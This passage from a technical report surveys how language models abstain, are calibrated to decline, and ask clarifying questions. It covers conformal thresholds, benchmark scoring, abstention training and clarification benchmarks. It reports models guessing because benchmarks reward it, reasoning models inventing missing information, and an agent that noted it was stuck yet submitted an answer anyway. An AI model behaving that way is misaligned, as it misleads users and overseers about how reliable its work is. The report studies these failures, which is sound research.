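All four guarantees are marginal, so a system that meets its target overall can still do badly on one group of questions. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a separate guarantee for each group, if someone defines the groups beforehand. The veterinary assistant could then have one threshold for dogs and another for reptiles, but it would need enough labelled questions about each. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) credits Cherian and colleagues (2024) with extending claim filtering to subgroups of prompts. A guarantee for every individual question would require further assumptions.

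### How much a system has to decline

A strict target for selective risk can force a system to decline many requests even if its score is perfect. Kotte derives the minimum share it must decline from that target, a, and the model's error rate before any abstention, m.

Let p be the share of requests that the system answers. Its answers may contribute at most p × a to the overall error rate. The declined requests contribute at most 1 − p, which happens if the model would have got every one of them wrong. Therefore

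m ≤ p × a + (1 − p),

and rearranging this shows that the system must decline at least (m − a)/(1 − a) of requests. If the model is wrong 30% of the time and the target is 5%, that is 0.25/0.95, or 26%. A perfect score reaches this minimum exactly. Out of 1,000 requests, it declines 263 that the model would get wrong and leaves 37 errors among 737 answers, which is 5%.

A better model can lower this floor, but a tighter bound or a larger calibration set can't. In Kotte's tests on finding names in news text with a 10% target, the floor was 36% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 16% for one with 72 billion. With a 5% target, a model that is wrong 8% of the time would have a floor of about 3%. An operator can estimate the model's error rate, m, from a small labelled sample and work out the floor before calibrating.

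A realistic score doesn't fully separate right answers from wrong ones, so the system has to decline more often. Suppose the same 1,000 answers fall into three groups.

| Score | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Medium | 300 | 84 | 28% |
| Low | 300 | 200 | 67% |

The system can release the high group, but adding the whole medium group would raise the error rate to 14%. To keep the rate at 5%, it can add only about 17 medium answers, so it has to decline 58% of requests instead of 26%. About 300 of the declined answers would have been right.

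The operator also has to allow for chance. If these 1,000 answers are the calibration set, the high group's 16 errors give a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 6% on its error rate, so the group fails a 5% target at 95% confidence. A stricter threshold doesn't help if the errors are spread evenly within the group, because it leaves fewer answers and so loosens the bound. With 10,000 calibration examples and the same proportions, the bound falls to about 4.6% and the group passes.

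If the score is unrelated to correctness, about 30% of the system's answers will be wrong whatever share of requests it answers, so the only way to guarantee a selective risk of 5% is to answer nothing.

Kotte's experiments suggest that these requirements are often too demanding for weaker models. He tried 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, with error targets of up to 20%, and the most successful bound certified a threshold in only 80 of them. These were mainly for tasks on which the models already made few errors. On factual questions, the models were wrong 62% of the time on average. A model with that error rate would have to decline at least 58% of the questions to meet a 10% target, and almost no thresholds were certified. Consistent with the guarantee, all 80 certified thresholds met their targets on test questions from the same data sets. In a separate experiment,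 14 of 16 runs missed the target after a move to a different data set.

### Thresholds under another name

Some designs that sound structural are thresholds on a score. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) describes a "structural abstention gate" that averages three signals: how well three sampled answers agree, how stable the answer is when the question is rephrased, and how many of its words appear in the supplied documents. The gate subtracts the average from 1 and blocks the answer if the result is above 0.55. This is statistical abstention, because the system produces an answer and then withholds it based on an estimate of its reliability.

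Like other scores, the gate can also pass a consistent answer that should have been withheld. Hintsanen gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ten questions for which two sources contradicted each other. With the gate alone, each model answered seven when it should have abstained. The models had picked one source and followed it consistently, so their answers agreed with each other and used words from the documents. The lowest values reported for the three signals on these answers are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, which combine to 0.54, just inside the limit. A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient made both models abstain on all ten questions, but it also made each model decline one of ten answerable questions.

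Hintsanen chose the 0.55 threshold without a calibration procedure, so the gate has no error guarantee. Calibrating the threshold would provide one, but a threshold strict enough to block these seven answers would also block any correct answers with similar scores.

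## The case for training the model itself to decline

Training can change a model's answers, including how often it says "I don't know" unprompted, whereas a threshold can only withhold a finished model's answers. The case for training rests on the claim that models guess because developers have rewarded them for guessing.

### Why models learn to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

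Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern it could use to work out ones it hasn't seen. They prove that a model that imitates the text well makes false statements at least about twice as often as it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid if its probabilities were used to classify them. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate the text badly.

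Developers can teach a model to admit ignorance during post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

According to Kalai and colleagues, the obstacle is how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. With four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. A model that says "I don't know" when it is uncertain will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

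Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, examined four widely used benchmarks covering general knowledge, sentence completion, programming and school mathematics, and found that none gives credit for abstaining. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark. When the key is wrong, a model earns the point by giving the same wrong answer and earns nothing by declining.

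### A stated confidence target

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would outweigh all the other tests. Each question would include a confidence target t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

Answering scores p − (1 − p) × penalty on average. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes this average zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher, so answering is better than abstaining whenever p exceeds t. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − t for abstaining.

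For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline.

The next table applies three scoring rules to the ten answers from the opening example. Seven of the ten were right, including six of the seven most confident.

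| Scoring rule | Answer all ten | Answer the top seven | Answer none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Target 0.5, so an error costs 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Target 0.75, so an error costs 3 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

The benchmark has to state the target because the best policy depends on it. A model should give many answers at a target of 0.5 that it should withhold at 0.9, and it has no basis for choosing unless the penalty is stated.

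In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again blame accuracy-based evaluation for unwarranted guessing. But penalizing wrong answers only changes when a guess is worth the risk, and a model also has to estimate its own chance of being right. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) put targets of 65% and 85% in the prompt for Qwen3-14B, an open model. Without further training, it answered 79% of trivia questions and got 43% of those wrong. A model that estimated its chances accurately and followed even the lower target would, on average, get at most 35% of its answers wrong.

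Ravikumar supports changing the benchmarks and calls it necessary but not sufficient. New scores would affect which models laboratories release, but would change training only where developers also train on the benchmark.

### What models do when they should decline

To build AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing data sets and kept those in which abstaining is sometimes the right response. They added three of their own by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. The benchmark's 20 data sets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or answers that have changed since the model's training.

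A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The main measure was abstention recall, the share of questions needing an abstention on which the model abstained. Across data sets, recall ranged from nearly perfect on questions whose answers are famously unknown to nearly zero on medical questions with missing details. Model size hardly mattered, as the versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall.

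Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt while reasoning. Letting them reason for longer improved accuracy but generally made abstention worse.

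As Ravikumar notes, the 24% averages only two pairs of models, but another result points the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues followed a model through successive stages of post-training and found that the stage rewarding verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. Ravikumar's explanation is that this kind of training never rewards declining, so the model learns to always answer. He cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on school mathematics alone made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available.

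The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are from 2024 and early 2025. More recent figures are available for *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones by the same amount and doesn't penalise abstaining. The implied confidence target is therefore 0.5, meaning that answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

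*Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, published by The Decoder, reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience in November 2025, and that the best scored 13. The leaders on the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

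The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not right, including partial answers and refusals. Because the denominator leaves out right answers, this rate is not the share of answers that are wrong. The table shows what the published figures imply, assuming the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

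| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share wrong among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |

(The first row adds to 101% because of rounding.) About three-quarters of Fable's answers are right, though a reader could easily take its rate of 69% to mean that most are wrong. A low rate can also mislead, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate in June 2026 was MiniCPM5-1B's, at 1%.

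Which of the two models in the table is better depends on the target. Fable is better if only accuracy counts. Carbon scores 54 to Fable's 46 with a one-point penalty per error, and leads by about 45 to 2 under a target of 0.75.

### Does training improve the decision to abstain?

A model can get a higher net score by knowing more or by declining the right questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two effects in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*.

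TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This builds a confidence target of 0.5 into the training, because answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

A model trained to decline is hard to compare with a threshold on a finished model because the two may answer different numbers of questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers. They adjust the threshold until it lets through as many answers as the trained model gives, then compare selective risk. They call this risk at matched coverage.

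For a method with coverage c, applied to a model that was wrong on a share r₀ of questions before any abstention, the selective risk is

r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans, the answering ability, is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of questions it answers. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

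For example, suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold and a trained version of the model each decline 40. If the original model would have got 34 of the declined questions wrong in both cases, the two methods have the same distinguishing ability, 85%. The threshold doesn't change the other 60 answers, so 16 of them are wrong, a risk of 26.7%. If training also corrects five of those errors and spoils two right answers, 13 are wrong and the risk is 21.7%. The trained model then looks better at abstaining, even though its lower risk comes entirely from the changes to its answers.

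Zhang and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern across three open models and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL's distinguishing ability averaged 84.3%, compared with 59.5% for a threshold on token probability and 84.6% for one on semantic entropy. TruthRL still had lower average risk because it also improved the answers; its answering ability averaged 5.1%.

This suggests a simpler method, which they call TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). The first stage gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", so it rewards the guessing that Kalai and colleagues want to discourage. The second stage then uses a confidence score and a threshold to remove the worst guesses.

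The next table gives the average selective risk at matched coverage. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples in which it says it doesn't know, and UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The last two columns use a probe as the confidence score.

| Method that trains abstention | Its own risk | Threshold on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
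| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Setting a threshold on the original model worked better than training it with R-Tuning or UCPO. TruthRL was much stronger. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where TAPS's risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower on average.

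Accuracy training sometimes damaged the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama. The probe was more stable because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. Anyone who trains a model should therefore refit its confidence score afterward.

The clearest advantage of TAPS is that an operator can change its threshold at any time, whereas a model trained with TruthRL has one built-in level of caution. Zhang and colleagues retrained the model with rewards of +0.5, 0 and −0.5 for abstaining. A right answer still scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so if p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 exceeds the reward for abstaining. The three versions should therefore have answered when p was above 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively.

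Giving the models the right incentive evidently didn't ensure that they acted on it. Their coverage barely changed. For Qwen2.5 on one set of questions, it was 47% with the strictest reward and 52% with the loosest. For Llama on another set, it fell from 46% to 38% when it should have risen. A model that knew its chances of being right and followed the 0.75 target would be wrong on at most 25% of its answers, but under that reward the error rate was above 25% in six of the nine combinations of model and data set.

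All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and every question had a factual answer. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether training helps much larger models, or helps with questions that contain a false premise or omit a necessary detail.

### Training the answerer or training a judge

Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a separate selector, a component that decides whether to release an answer. They tested both on Qwen3-14B at confidence targets of 65% and 85%. They used the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues multiplied by 1 − t, where t is the confidence target. At a target of 85%, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong one −0.85 and an abstention 0.

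To train the selector, the researchers had the original model answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each, then trained a modified copy to predict which of the 8,000 answers were right. They used a held-out calibration set to turn its predictions into probabilities. For the simpler "calibrated filter", they instead asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the reply. The table averages the two targets, with the error rate pooled over all answers.

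| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Selective risk, TriviaQA | Mean score, TriviaQA | Mean score, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reinforcement-learning recipe | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker. Terven and colleagues tried four recipes with three runs each, and which recipes did better changed from run to run. Each run used only 504 questions, so larger runs might have worked better.

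They also identify a flaw in how the model learns about the target. Training compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same question. If every response is an answer, raising the target from 65% to 85% lowers every score by 0.2 points, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can learn directly from the penalty for an error only when some of its responses are abstentions.

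Terven and colleagues had one person review 150 responses with help from ChatGPT, and the review found 40 correct answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Correcting these labels barely changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, no method clearly beat always abstaining, with or without the corrections.

### Where the decision happens inside a model

Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible next token. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring one that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". They call the difference between the two scores the commit-abstain margin. In ten open models, the sign of this margin matched whether the model answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

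A trained refusal looks like an ordinary reply, but the model behaves much as if it had a confidence score with a threshold at zero. In this report's terms, that is closer to statistical than to structural abstention, though nobody has calibrated the threshold.

The margin scored 0.81 on average at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, where 0.5 is chance, but it favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

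To find which parts of the model produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each attention head (a part that moves information between words) and to each of the layers that process the result. They then followed three steps:

1. Adjust the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Repeat this with pressure to turn every dial up, and note which stay down. They label these parts as promoting abstention.
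3. Repeat it with pressure to turn every dial down, and note which stay up. They label these parts as promoting answers.

The labelled parts made up about 5% of a typical model. Those that promote answers tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention tended to be in later ones and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. Earlier research had linked some hallucinations to circuits that misfire when they recognise a name, but it hadn't explained why a model answers despite having signs that it shouldn't.

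It is a little too simple to divide the model into parts that promote answering and later, weaker parts that promote declining. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts labelled as promoting answers, the models answered more often, with 31.7% of decisions switching from declining to answering and only 3.4% switching the other way. Their explanation is that these parts also carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

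A small classifier that read the circuit's activity made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own margin. It declined 13% of answerable questions, down from 32%. On two data sets it hadn't seen in training, it beat the margin by about seven percentage points. Models therefore contain information about answerability that isn't fully used in their replies. Better training could make use of it, but so could a better external score. The study didn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so the circuit may not help with those.

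### Forecasting success before trying

A model could save time by deciding before it starts whether it can solve a problem. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models to choose between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger system.

Yang and colleagues had each model attempt every problem five times to find out which ones it could solve. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for predicting whether it could solve a problem. They scored the predictions with macro F1, which gives equal weight to the two possible answers and equals 1 if every prediction is right. Training raised the scores from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89 in mathematics, and from 0.42–0.55 to 0.57–0.69 in science.

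Training a model to forecast can also change what it can solve. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to output only the choice, without any reasoning, the models kept on average just 34% of their earlier performance in mathematics and 20% in science, so a forecast that was accurate before this training would be badly wrong afterwards. Reinforcement learning preserved performance almost completely. Yang and colleagues tested each model again after training to compare its forecasts with its new abilities.

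A separate probe avoids this problem because it does not change the model, but its forecasts were less accurate. On mathematics, it scored about 0.7 for two small Qwen models, compared with about 0.85 for reinforcement learning.

The trained models could have learned only which problems are hard for models in general. Yang and colleagues tested this on programming problems by comparing each model's choices with its own success rate and with that of an unrelated model. The choices tracked the model's own success more closely, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.32 after accounting for the other model's success. Correlations with the other model's success, after accounting for the model's own, were only 0.04 to 0.09. This suggests that the choices reflect some self-knowledge, but not much.

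The forecasts helped divide work between models. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of a set of mathematics problems by itself, and a much larger model solved 86%. When the small model chose which problems to pass to the larger one, the pair solved 80%, compared with 72% when the same number were passed on at random.

The mathematics forecasts give too little assurance to a user who receives only one answer, though, because Yang and colleagues counted a problem as solvable if at least one of the five attempts was right. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass that test 67% of the time, but 80% of its individual answers would be wrong.

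### Certifying a model that declines on its own

Training makes some responses more likely, but it does not by itself guarantee a limit on how often the finished model answers new questions wrongly. Someone therefore has to measure the error rate on a calibration set.

An operator can bound the error rate of a model trained to decline by treating the model as a fixed rule. If it answers 600 of 1,000 independent calibration questions and gets 60 wrong, its observed selective risk is 10%. The Clopper–Pearson bound then puts the true risk at no more than about 12%, with 95% confidence. The operator doesn't have to correct for trying many thresholds, because there is only one rule to test.

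That is a drawback if the operator needs a risk of 5%. Retraining with a harsher penalty may not help, as the TruthRL experiments showed. With an added confidence score, the operator can withhold more answers but can't recover good answers to questions the model has already declined. Any later training can also change the failure region, so the operator has to calibrate again.

A certificate also covers only questions like those in the calibration set. Terven and colleagues calibrated their selector on TriviaQA and then used it unchanged on Natural Questions. Their target was 85% accuracy, which allows up to 15% of the released answers to be wrong. The error rate was 11% on TriviaQA but 34% on Natural Questions.

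## Asking the user instead of declining

A model that declines to give a dose for a dog because it doesn't know the dog's weight could often give the right one if it asked. Asking works because the owner knows the weight and the model can calculate the dose from it. A question doesn't help if the model can't do the task even with full information. For example, a model that can't prove a theorem still won't be able to prove it after asking which notation the user prefers. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows formally that an answer has no value if it doesn't change what the system believes, what it is authorized to do or the value of its later actions. Asking for such an answer only takes up the user's time.

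### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Assign a loss of 10 to an error and a loss of 1 to a question. If the system acts on the more likely reading, its expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If it asks and the user answers correctly, the loss is 1, so it should ask. With these losses, asking is better whenever the more likely reading has a probability below 0.9.

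*Value of Information* (2026) extends this rule to any number of readings, actions and answers. For each possible question, the system works out how good its best action would be after each answer and averages over the answers. It then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no net value is positive.

The example assumes that the system always succeeds once it has the right reading. The next table drops that assumption and adds the option of declining, with a penalty of 2. This is the same fraction of the penalty for an error as in the earlier illustration of Chow's rule.

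| Chance of failing with the right reading | Act now | Ask, then act | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 5.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 9 | 2 |

At 30%, asking is better than guessing, but declining is better than both. At 80%, the question isn't even worth its own cost.

A question can also remove a lot of uncertainty without being useful. If a dog's dose depends only on its weight, asking for the breed rules out hundreds of possibilities but doesn't change the answer once the weight is known. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore bases the decision to ask on the value of the information, and compares this with a version that seeks the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

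### An empty slot or a doubtful score

A system has to detect that something may be missing before it can apply the rule. Wu's sales-reporting system compares the request with a template's list of required slots, so it doesn't need to estimate probabilities. But it checks only for what somebody put on the list. If a dosing template has a slot for weight but none for kidney disease, a system like this will never ask about kidney disease.

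An undecomposed model has no such list. It can sample several interpretations and ask the user when they differ, or it can judge directly whether the request is ambiguous. Either method might catch a problem that nobody anticipated, but both produce estimates, so the system will sometimes ask about a clear request or fail to ask about an unclear one.

A score can also be low either because the request is unclear or because the task is hard, and only an unclear request calls for a question. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a method by Suri and colleagues separates uncertainty about what the user specified from uncertainty in the model's predictions. The method applies to the parameters of software tools, which are much like Wu's slots. A designer could use a fixed list to find what is missing and an estimate to decide whether it is worth asking about.

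### A robot that asks for help, with a guarantee

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were, to their knowledge, the first to apply conformal prediction to planning with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, calibrates the decision to ask. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo then works as follows:

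1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system records the probability of each letter. This avoids comparing the probabilities of sentences of different lengths.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a calibrated threshold. These options form the prediction set.
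4. If the set contains exactly one listed step, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose from the set, or to stop it if the right option isn't there. A person who chooses E describes the right step.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35. Both stay in the set, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the probabilities were 0.85 and 0.10, it would use the plastic bowl without asking.

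Ren, Dixit and colleagues set the threshold using 400 scenarios in which people labelled the right option. It is low enough that the set includes the right option in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new scenarios, where ε is the failure rate the operator accepts. If the person always helps correctly, the robot can fail only when the right option is missing from the set, so it completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of tasks. They choose the threshold so that this holds for 99% of possible sets of calibration scenarios. They also prove that the option sets are as small as possible on average if the model's probabilities are accurate, but the completion guarantee doesn't need that assumption.

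The guarantee limits the failure rate across all tasks, including those where the robot gets help. If a robot asks for help on 70% of tasks and ε is 15%, it could fail half of the tasks it does alone without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also counts a task as a failure if a person stops it, although stopping is much safer than putting a metal bowl in the microwave. An operator who worries mainly about unaided errors would have to measure those separately.

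### From one step to several

Calibrating each step separately isn't enough for a longer task. If the right option is in the set 95% of the time at each of five independent steps, all five sets will contain it only 77% of the time. The steps usually aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot faces next.

KnowNo treats the whole task as one calibration example and scores it by the step where the right option has the lowest probability. If the right options at three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task's score is 0.4. A threshold of 0.4 or lower would then keep the right option at every step. The robot can apply the threshold at each step without knowing the later ones, and the guarantee covers the complete task.

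Ren, Dixit and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences. The language model knew only some of those preferences. They aimed for a 75% completion rate and compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options until the model's probabilities for them reach a chosen total. They adjusted that total so that both methods planned equally well in simulation, then ran 50 trials of each on the real robot.

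| Method | Steps with help | Trials with help | Right plan | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 58% | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 100% | 76% | 72% |
| No help | 0% | 0% | 41% | 38% |

Asking nearly doubled the completion rate, but the robot needed help in almost every trial. The guarantee covers only the plan, and the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. In simulated single-step tasks, KnowNo stayed closer to its 85% target than the other methods.

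A poor model makes the robot ask for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, KnowNo still reached its target for planning in a kitchen task, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with a version of Google's PaLM 2.

The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee requires people to help faithfully. If a robot asks for help in 92% of trials and the person gives a wrong answer in a tenth of those, a guaranteed completion rate of 75% can fall to about 66%. The proof also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

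### Do models notice what is missing?

Early tests found that language models could often identify the right question to ask in simple problems, but less often in harder ones. In *QuestBench* (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview picked the right question 98% and 91% of the time on two sets of grade-school mathematics problems, but only 50% of the time on logic problems and 42% on planning problems. The models in these tests are now well out of date.

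Coding agents, which edit and run programs on a user's behalf, face a harder task because nobody tells them that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to remove details from 500 reports of software problems, and a second copy of GPT-4o, which had the full report, to play the user. None of the six models tested asked questions unless the prompt told it to. Even with encouragement, only Claude Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) were good at telling incomplete reports from complete ones.

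Requiring models to ask questions raised success rates by up to 74% compared with not asking. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 recovered only 54%. Qwen 3 Coder wasted some questions by asking which files to change, then searching the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of problems when it obtained this information and 55% when it didn't, though the two groups contained different problems.

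*RealSWE* (2026) suggests that the most useful detail to ask for is what the program should do when the task is a bug fix, and why the user wants the feature when the task is to add one. An agent can't reliably find either by reading the code.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask at the right time. The study took 300 software and database tasks that models could mostly solve and put three to five gaps in each, where a gap was a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or a contradiction. Agents could ask a tool for the missing information, but it supplied this only if their question targeted one of the gaps. The table shows results for two of the four models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

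| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models can do the work but lack judgement about when to ask. This seems right, but the models notice gaps more often than the drop in solved tasks suggests, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. If a model has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it will find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it will find all four at least once 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on databases.

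A model that notices a gap doesn't always ask about it, either. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Most gaps became apparent only after work had begun, so checking for empty slots at the start would probably miss many of them unless someone had already listed what each task needs.

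Training can make models better at asking. The researchers rewarded Qwen3 32B with 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, they added a bonus equal to the share of gaps the model had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more of the held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned more than a list of things to ask about databases. As of June 2026, the highest score on Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard was Claude Opus 4.7's 28% across both kinds of task.

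### What asking adds to task success

Newer models do much better when instructed to ask questions first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, each of which paid at least $4,000. An agent could ask a simulated client any number of questions, but then had to write the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks, the most of the nine models tested, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63%.

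For two weaker models, the researchers also measured success without any questions and with the complete requirements.

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

This roughly measures how much asking questions can help. Asking added 43 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, and perfect questions that were perfectly understood might have added another 26. The model failed the remaining 25% of tasks even with complete requirements, so it mainly lacked the ability to do them.

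A model can also misunderstand the answer it gets or fail to apply it. When the researchers later quizzed the nine models on requirements that the client had fully explained, the models got between 2.8% and 6.4% of them wrong. For another 6% to 8% of all requirements, the model described the requirement correctly but its software failed the corresponding test.

These results are much better than those on HiL-Bench, but newer models are only one possible reason. SWE-Clar instructs the agent to clarify important details, whereas agents on HiL-Bench have to discover the gaps while working. SWE-Clar's simulated client is also unusually helpful. It knows all the requirements and always replies, and a second model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent receives it.

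Evidence from real use is less conclusive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35%, the largest share, were to offer a choice between approaches.

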